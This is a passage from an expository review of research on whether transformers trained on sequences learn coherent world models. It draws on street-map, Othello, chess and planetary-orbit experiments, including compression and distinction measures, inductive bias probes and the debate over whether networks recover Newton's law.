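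The results are much less helpful when a model's output replaces an experiment. A generator can choose a string that is likely to be valid, but a scientist usually wants to know about a particular case. After seeing 7 and 10, the learner can safely produce 13, but it cannot determine whether 8 belongs to the sequence.

Real networks may also produce invalid strings. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal sequence. They trained 24 networks on chess games and found that none was sound. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when its opponent played the legal moves that the network rated most likely. It did so in 97 percent of games when the opponent chose legal moves to provoke an error.

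### Agents that reach many goals

By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see its current state. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another never changes. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities.

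The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in a row, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues then show how to estimate each *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For example, if *P* is 0.3, *δ* is 0.1 and the agent can handle 101 sub-goals in a row, the error is at most about 0.07. Lowering that limit to 0.007 would require an agent that can handle about 10,000.

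To extract the estimate, the researcher offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds with probability 0.3. Before making ten attempts, the robot must use its first action to bet on either "at most *r* successes" or "more than *r* successes". The chance of at most two successes is 38 percent, and of at most three, 65 percent. An ideal robot therefore bets on "more than" when *r* is 2 and on "at most" when *r* is 3. A researcher who sees only this switch can infer that the probability is between roughly 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts would narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

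Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and shrank with *n* at about the predicted rate.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. It only needs to know which action is best, so we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. An agent with longer goals can still know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the bound in the example above allows an error of 0.005, five times the probability. That could matter in science, where the rare outcome may be the interesting one.

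The theorem applies to agents pursuing goals, so it doesn't cover a network that only forecasts orbits. It also assumes the environment stays the same when the goals change. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes to the environment requires more knowledge, including what causes what. An agent that could steer a spacecraft to any planet might therefore be unable to predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

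### Extensions and objections in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to extract the model from an agent that does not act at random.

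The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which then never knows where it is. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes acknowledges that such an agent could reach a goal without realising it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in this environment would not need to know the probabilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent observes only its own history and has to hold any knowledge of the world in memory.

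Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the original theorem are unnatural. They consider an agent that is optimal for a single goal, collecting as much of one kind of reward as possible. If an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, learning the agent's choices provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. This is because the agent picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, and each possible set of choices is optimal in an equal share of environments.

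For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, although a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. Perfect performance at one task is therefore weak evidence of a world model. The two results are compatible, because the bets that Richens and colleagues use test every probability in turn. For a scientific model, this suggests that success at many different tasks is much better evidence than a high score on one. The original theorem is harder to apply to a research agent, because nobody knows the best possible chance of making a given discovery and so nobody can calculate *δ*.

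### Finite data and idealised worlds

The theorems of Gold and of Kleinberg and Mullainathan concern what happens eventually, with no limit on the number of examples. Arenas and colleagues asked how many examples a generator needs when the list of candidate languages is finite. The difficulty comes from strings that several candidates share. If two candidates have exactly 1,000 strings in common, an adversary can reveal all of them, and the generator then has no new string that is sure to be valid.

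For *N* regular languages, each with an automaton of at most *s* states and an alphabet of two letters, 2 to the power *s*ᴺ examples are always enough. With three languages and five states, that is 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Some families do need numbers of examples that grow this fast. For context-free languages, which can include nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number, even for two known grammars. These results describe worst cases, and useful models learn from far less data, but the results show that a guarantee of eventual success may have no practical value.

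*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) finds that a limited number of false examples adds little to the number of examples needed, while feedback can sometimes reduce that number exponentially. In the example with three languages, suppose the learner can check whether one string is valid. If it picks a string that is valid in some of the languages but not others, the answer rules out at least one language. If two remain, the bound is 2²⁵, or about 34 million examples. A laboratory test of a well-chosen candidate provides the same kind of information.

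All these guarantees also assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, or that the environment has a fixed, finite set of states. Planets have continuous positions, and a scientist studying a new system may not know what its states are. The theorems do not determine which of the many models that fit a finite dataset a transformer will learn. That depends on its inductive bias, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

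## Experiments with street maps and board games

To find out what a transformer learns in practice, researchers often train one on sequences from a world whose rules they know completely, such as a street map or a board game. They can then check every answer the network gives against those rules, unlike a biologist studying an unfamiliar protein.

### Measuring compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues designed two measures of coherence for these experiments. Compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, such as "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" on the row of five squares. Distinction measures whether the network allows different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

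On a street map, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. To measure compression, the researchers picked a state at random and generated two random routes of equal length, A and B, that reach it. The network produced 30 complete continuations of route A, and the researchers calculated the probability it gave each turn in those continuations when they followed route B instead. The pair failed if any turn had a probability below 1 percent. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass, so a perfect map scores 1.

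Distinction has two scores, both based on continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows after a history leading to the first state but not after one leading to the second. Precision is the share of differences in the network's behaviour that match real differences on the map. A network that allowed every turn everywhere would have a recall of zero.

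### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of New York City taxi rides and placed them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then generated the routes themselves to make three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks.

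By the usual tests, the networks did extremely well. On trips they had not seen in training, between 96 and 99 percent of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. A probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity. The new measures gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
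|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half the tests it gave conflicting answers about a single state.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program started with the real intersections and no streets, and followed 6,400 routes turn by turn. It added a real street whenever one matched the turn. When none did, it added the false street that let the rest of the route continue for longest, within limits on street length and the number of streets at an intersection. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets.

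Occasional errors might produce a few false streets even if a network had a correct map. To test this, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random turn in 20 percent of them, matching the share of the random-walk network's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one. Random errors therefore don't explain the strange streets, but the test doesn't rule out errors that happen mainly in certain situations.

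### Detours

The researchers next tested whether the networks could cope with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
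| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path network was fragile. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network had few problems until detours were very frequent. When the researchers made each detour the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, it still completed 93 percent of routes at a detour rate of 50 percent, and 51 percent at a rate of 75 percent.

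### A faithful map used unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network and concluded that it does contain an accurate map. They averaged its internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy. Probes also predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections left out of their training.

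The researchers then tested whether the network relies on these patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. If the network relies on the patterns, it should choose the turn that would be correct from the substituted intersection. It did so more than half the time for 94 percent of the intersections they tested.

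Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the patterns for different intersections, which occurs because the network fits more than 4,500 patterns into a small part of its internal activity. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal only there. Often the turn is still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The errors are concentrated in situations where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These situations made up 0.1 percent of the total on ordinary rides and 5.4 percent on rides like those behind the reconstructed map. On the latter rides, they accounted for 57 percent of the illegal moves.

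They also question what the compression score measures. They kept the pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Yet they could read the correct position at the end of both routes in 99.8 percent of all cases, so the failures came mostly from errors later in the continuations.

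Under the scoring rule, one such error is enough to fail a pair. Continuations towards the most distant destinations were typically 85 moves long, so 30 of them contain about 2,550 turns. If each turn had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of falling below the threshold, only about 8 percent of pairs would pass.

This reply is convincing for the random-walk network, but it doesn't explain all of the incoherence. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the correct position signal, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The reply also doesn't apply to the shortest-path network, in which they could reliably read the taxi's position at only 13 percent of intersections.

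For someone who only wants directions, a network that uses a good map unreliably can be as bad as one with a poor map. The difference matters more to someone trying to fix the network, who might add long trips to its training data, or to a scientist hoping to extract what it has learned. A scientist who studied only the network's outputs could wrongly conclude that it had no map.

### Othello and the value of bad moves

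In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's pieces flips them to their own colour. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The championship network scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00.

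The networks differed just as much when the researchers replaced some of their moves with random legal ones. Replacing 1 percent of moves reduced the championship network's share of valid games from 100 to 66 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 5 percent. The synthetic-game network produced valid games at least 97 percent of the time, even when the researchers replaced half its moves.

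The likely reason is that experts rarely make terrible moves. In a record of their games, a legal but foolish move may be as rare as an illegal one, so a network trained to predict the next move has little evidence to tell them apart. Training data made up of shortest paths lack the same kind of evidence, because shortest paths never include a legal turn in the wrong direction. Scientific data often have a similar bias, because journals tend to publish experiments that worked.

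The taxi study used 31 times as many random walks as shortest paths, so it didn't completely separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But quantity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a network for 30 complete passes through the shortest-path data, and its compression score was still only 0.11.

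### A chess opponent that provokes illegal moves

The lesson about varied data is less simple in chess. Balogh and Jelasity trained their 24 networks by applying four training methods to each of six collections, three of random games and three of games by people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time.

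Each network then played 1,000 games against each of several opponents, starting from a different ten-move opening each time. The opponents made only legal moves, and won if the network made an illegal one. For each legal move it could make, the most effective opponent calculated the probability the network would assign to its most likely illegal reply. It then played the move that made this probability highest.

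The table shows how often two of the networks, both trained by ordinary next-token prediction, eventually made an illegal move. Some of the figures for human games are approximate.

| Opponent's choice of move | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 39% | 86% |
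| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Least likely according to the network | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Most likely according to the network | 17% | 29% | 35% |

At first, the network trained on human games seems much more reliable. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its preference for good moves kept games in familiar positions, so they started some games with random legal moves. After 60 of these, 30 by each side, its failure rate against the strongest opponent more than doubled, but remained below the 97 percent for the network trained on random games. The human collection was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of game, but random training data did not produce the clear advantage in chess that it seemed to give in Othello.

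Balogh and Jelasity also tried training methods intended to teach the rules more directly. One method trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting only the move played. They write that this method improved soundness, but the final failure rates were mostly higher. With ten million random games, the failure rate rose from 97 to 99 percent against the strongest opponent and from 17 to 90 percent against the opponent that played the network's own preferred moves.

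The length of the games may explain part of this. No training game lasted more than 150 moves, and many networks, especially those trained on all legal moves, suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. The final rates could therefore understate how well the networks played earlier in the game. But the rules of chess don't change after move 150, so the failures are also evidence that these networks had not learned the rules in a general form.

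Another method trained the network to report the position of every piece as well as predict the next move. This made almost no difference. For the ten million random games, the failure rate against the strongest opponent was 98 percent instead of 97.

This fits their finding that the board a probe can read has little causal role in most of the networks' moves. One opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible, but it was often no better at provoking illegal moves than an opponent that moved at random. Of the illegal moves it provoked from the network trained on ten million random games, only 14 percent would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too, but the network played them anyway. However, their probes read only the network's last layer, and Beckmann's interventions on the taxi network worked best at the eleventh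 of 48 layers. A board represented in earlier layers of the chess networks could still influence their moves.

### When the network can see the board

Much of the difficulty may lie in reconstructing the board from a list of moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this by giving a network a full description of the board before each move. They trained it on more than 500 million positions, each with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. They excluded all positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

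The network made a legal move in all 2,000 ordinary test positions, in 99.6 percent of puzzles with the kinds of position the researchers had removed from its training data, and in 96 to 98 percent of positions from four other unfamiliar sets. Even on strange boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were legal, although it found Stockfish's top move only 2 percent of the time. What it had learned about how the pieces move carried over to new positions much better than its strategy did.

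This network learned from the best moves only, so a lack of bad moves in the training data doesn't always prevent a network from learning rules. The comparison with Balogh and Jelasity's networks is loose, because this network was about three times as large and its legality test covered single moves instead of whole games. Still, the comparison suggests that scientists may get more reliable predictions if they can measure a system's current state and give it to the network, instead of having the network infer it from a long history.

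### Training networks to look further ahead

On the row of five squares, squares 2 and 3 allow the same next moves but different sequences of two moves. A network trained to predict several tokens at once might therefore be more likely to represent states correctly. Zhong and colleagues tested this method, called multi-token prediction, and found that it can also teach the network false connections.

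In the researchers' smallest example, the only two routes are A to C to E and B to D to E. Training a simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened its connection from A to D, even though neither route includes that step. This happened because C and D both lead to E, which made them partly interchangeable in training. To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers added a penalty that pulls the network's prediction of its future internal activity towards the activity it has after processing the real intermediate steps.

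On the shortest-path taxi data, the best version raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143. With a 1 percent chance of detours, it raised the share of valid routes from 0.692 to 0.733. But distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so the network became slightly better at treating routes to the same state alike and worse at telling different states apart.

A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has little need to keep a compact summary of the current state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a different task to encourage such summaries. They trained a small second network to predict the transformer's next internal summary from its current summary and the next token, and trained the transformer alongside it to produce summaries that made this prediction possible. They prove that if the predictions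 of both the next token and the next summary are perfect, each summary contains everything from the past that is useful for predicting the future.

With random-walk taxi data, this method raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under 75 percent random detours from 85 to 95 percent, although multi-token prediction did equally well on detours. All these networks were trained for six passes through the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues used one, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

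Beckmann and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared two networks of equal size. Predicting the next summary raised compression from 0.52 to 0.56 and success on detours from 77.5 to 78.5 percent. It improved the internal map more, raising the accuracy of the street probes from 82 to 95 percent. On this street map, the training data mattered far more than the objective. Replacing noisy shortest paths with random walks raised compression from 0.05 to 0.52 in networks of the same design.

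### From closed worlds to science

These experiments are strong evidence that a network can be accurate without being coherent. The shortest-path network chose legal turns almost every time, and a probe could usually read its location, but a single detour often made it fail. If checking for legal turns and probing for location can mislead researchers who know every street, scientists shouldn't rely on those tests alone in a domain where they don't know the rules.

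The experiments can't show how often scientific models have the same problem. The networks are small, and each learned one task from scratch. The street maps and board games have a finite number of states, no measurement error and rules that never change. A general-purpose language model can also do things these networks can't, such as write a program that stores the map and searches it for a route.

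The idea behind the compression measure could still be useful in science, because researchers can apply it without knowing the full set of rules. A chemist who knows only that two procedures produce the same compound can check whether a model predicts the same properties for both.

However, results from board games may not carry over to physical systems. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers of the same design on several versions of Othello and on a simulated world in which two discs move at constant speed. Probes could read the state well in every case. In standard Othello, the researchers could also change the board represented inside the network and get moves that fitted the new board. This worked less well each time they simplified the rules.

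In the world of discs, changing the positions that the probes had found did not reliably move the discs in the network's next prediction. The network seems to predict the next image by shifting and refining recent images, without forming a single representation of where the discs are. The researchers could set the positions with another method, trained to translate a simulator's state directly into the network's internal activity. But this method appeared to work by giving the network an approximation of the next image, so its success doesn't show that the network represents the discs as a physicist would.

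## Experiments with planetary orbits

The experiments on street maps and board games mostly tested networks on the task they had learned, predicting the next move. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues adapted a network to a different task. They first trained it to predict planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly. When they then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. Other researchers have since argued that the failure came from how the network received its data, or from the test itself.

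### The inductive bias probe

Suppose a network has learned the row of five squares. After a few examples of lists of moves with labels attached, its inductive bias should lead it to give the same label to any two lists that end on the same square. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test that they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't examine the network's internal activity. For the row of squares, it works like this:

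1. The researchers give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. They pick 100 lists of moves and attach to each the label of the square where it ends.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. They record the labels that the copy predicts for other lists of moves.
5. They do this 100 times, with new labels and a fresh copy of the original network each time.

In a larger world, the examples may not cover every state, and either label would be reasonable for a state they miss. The researchers therefore compare the network's answers with one another instead of marking each one right or wrong. One measure, respecting state, is how often two histories that end in the same state get the same label. The other, distinguishing state, is how often two histories that end in different states get different labels.

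In this invented example, four fine-tuned copies label three lists of moves:

| Copy | "right" (square 2) | "right, right, left" (square 2) | "right, right" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two lists that end on square 2 get the same label from three of the four copies, so the share for respecting state is 3/4. Each copy gives two comparisons between square 2 and square 3. The labels differ in three of the eight, so the share for distinguishing state is 3/8. A perfect learner would reach 1 for respecting state but only about 1/2 for distinguishing it, because two random labels match half the time. The published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

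### Rows of squares and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied this test to five kinds of network trained on rows of two to five squares. Chang told MIT that with two or three squares, the model had "a pretty good inductive bias toward the actual state". The scores fell as the rows got longer. With five squares, the transformer's preferred next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer may have done worse because it has less need for such a summary.

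In Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves, which would put squares 2, 3 and 4 in the row of five together. They calculated the distinguishing score separately for states with the same legal moves and states with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the row, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five kinds of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same.

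They also fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole Othello board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Training on the next move directly rewards a network for learning which moves are legal, but rewards it less for learning about pieces that will matter only later.

### Othello results that point the other way

The paper's own tables also contain evidence that the Othello transformer had learned something useful about the board. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer three new questions about the pieces, and did the same with an untrained transformer, whose internal numbers started out random:

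| Test | Untrained transformer | Transformer trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing state | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Does black have more pieces in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Does black have more pieces on the edge squares? | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

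Training on Othello games did not improve the transformer's scores on the probe, and it worsened the score for distinguishing boards. But the same training reduced the transformer's errors on the first question about the pieces from about 25 percent to 4 percent.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. They combine the two measures into a ratio, respecting ÷ (1 − distinguishing), and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on the three questions, but they give only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Recalculated from their tables, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so the networks with higher ratios did worse. One untrained network with an extreme ratio strongly affects these correlations, but all three stay negative without it.

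A possible reason is that the probe assigns random labels to whole boards, so two boards that differ by one piece are as likely to get different labels as two boards with nothing in common. The three questions depend on piece counts, and a network can answer them with partial information about the board. The scores also change with the number of examples. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The probe shows that these networks don't treat each board as a single state by default, but it appears to be a poor guide to which network will adapt best to a practical task.

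### From positions to forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Each sun had between half and five times the mass of ours, and each planet had at most a thousandth of our Sun's mass. The simulation included the sun's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on one another. They recorded positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the others, which produced 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next token.

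The transformer's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. *R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. A high score is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, compared with always guessing the average position on its orbit. The transformer's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

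The states of a solar system vary continuously, unlike squares in a row, so two states can be similar without being identical. The researchers therefore compared the network with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities instead of a list of past positions. They created 100 small datasets whose answers were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They then calculated how much each learner's answers differed between pairs of inputs, averaged over the datasets. If the network extrapolated from the true state, it would give similar answers for the same pairs as the oracle. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

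The researchers next fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force for 1 percent of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor, and many had the wrong magnitude or direction. An oracle that predicted each remaining force from the two labelled observations with the most similar true states did well.

### Searching for a formula

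The researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's answers followed. The program combines variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas, then repeatedly selects and alters them, favouring those that are accurate and short. Here it could use the two masses, the distance, constants, addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. These ten kinds of symbol can form 10²⁰ strings of length 20, so the program can test only a tiny fraction of them.

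The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, each with one planet. They then ran the search on five random samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies. Here *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ is the sun's mass and *r* is the distance between them:

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
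| Network, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |
| Oracle, all five galaxies | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

Three of the network's formulas don't include distance, and their values can't vary by more than a factor of two. In the simulated systems, a sun pulls on a planet about 20,000 times as strongly at 0.3 astronomical units, the smallest typical distance, as it does at 42 astronomical units.

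Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same set of test systems, so if the network had a single law, the search should have found it in every sample. A more cautious reading is that no simple formula fitted the network's predictions well, and the search settled on a different poorly fitting formula each time. The oracle's results show that the search could find Newton's law when the predictions followed it.

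The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that this transformer is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and that a larger one might succeed. But greater size alone may not be enough, since three commercial language models from 2025 also did poorly on a version of the force task.

### Whether the path determines the force

A more basic objection to the force test is that the network receives only positions, and even someone who knew Newton's laws could not calculate the force from those. Dividing Newton's force, *GMm*/*r*², by the planet's mass, *m*, gives an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², which depends only on the sun's mass, *M*, and the distance, *r*. A planet ten times as heavy would therefore follow the same path under ten times the force.

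Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the true force at two moments from each test system to the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within a system, so only the distance changes the force. If the force is 12 at one astronomical unit, it must be 3 at two units, whatever the masses. But the network received these forces during training, not in its input. To use them, it had to store something about each of 1,000 test systems in its parameters and retrieve it when given that system again. The oracle received the masses directly, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

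The objection doesn't explain the poor results for our own solar system. There, the researchers divided every force in a planet's sequence by the largest one in that sequence. This cancels both masses and leaves

relative force = (*r*ₘᵢₙ/*r*)²

where *r*ₘᵢₙ is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. The direction of the force doesn't depend on the masses either.

The researchers also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair visibly circle a common centre, and the lighter one has the larger orbit. The ratio of the orbits' sizes gives the ratio of the masses, and the time per orbit gives their total, so the positions do determine the force. They again provided two true values from each test sequence. The network still did poorly on the inductive bias probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave *m*₁/*e*^*r*. In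 this formula, the force correctly weakens with distance, but it does so exponentially instead of with the square of the distance, and one of the masses is missing. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from the five formulas but does not overturn the main result.

### Continuous positions and short memories

Liu and colleagues argue that the network failed because it received the positions as arbitrary bin labels, each of which it converts into a list of numbers. They took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to recover each bin's position from its list with a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, using the same weights for every bin. The *R*² was about 0.86. For positions spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units, this means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

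To calculate gravity, the network needs accurate distances. It might have stored the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and its excellent forecasts suggest that it had much better information somewhere. But they found that a good linear map was possible with fewer bins or more data. In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, the error of the map followed

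1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and undoing this takes about 2.2 times as much data.

The network can instead take the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. With continuous coordinates, small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input for the next step, and a simulated planet may crash into its sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

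This still did not produce a Newtonian network. When the network could use the last 100 positions, a probe could read the length, width and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with an *R*² of only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's laws. If the time between observations, Δ*t*, is short, then

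next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in the simulation's units, gravity moves each new position about 0.04 units towards the sun. To predict accurately, a network with such a short memory therefore has to calculate something very close to the force.

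The network with the longer memory made better long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Researchers who chose between the two networks by forecast accuracy would pick the Keplerian one, even if they wanted to discover the law of gravity.

This reply shows that fairly general assumptions can change what a transformer learns, but it does not fully answer the original study. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces or run the inductive bias probe. They also gave every sun the same mass, so their Newtonian network did not have to account for heavier suns. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough to predict the next one, because a learner needs at least three to measure how sharply the path bends.

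*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network that recovered one of Kepler's laws from simulated positions and velocities. The law implies that the number of orbits a planet completes in a given time is proportional to its average distance from its sun raised to the power −1.5. The researchers compared the network's learned frequencies with the orbit sizes and found a power of −1.4991. This is very close, but the relationship describes the timing of orbits and not the force behind them. Their formula also contains no mass, which suggests that all the planets orbited identical suns.

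### Reading the force without retraining the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that the original test was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left its weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe to predict forces from the activity of one of its deeper layers. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

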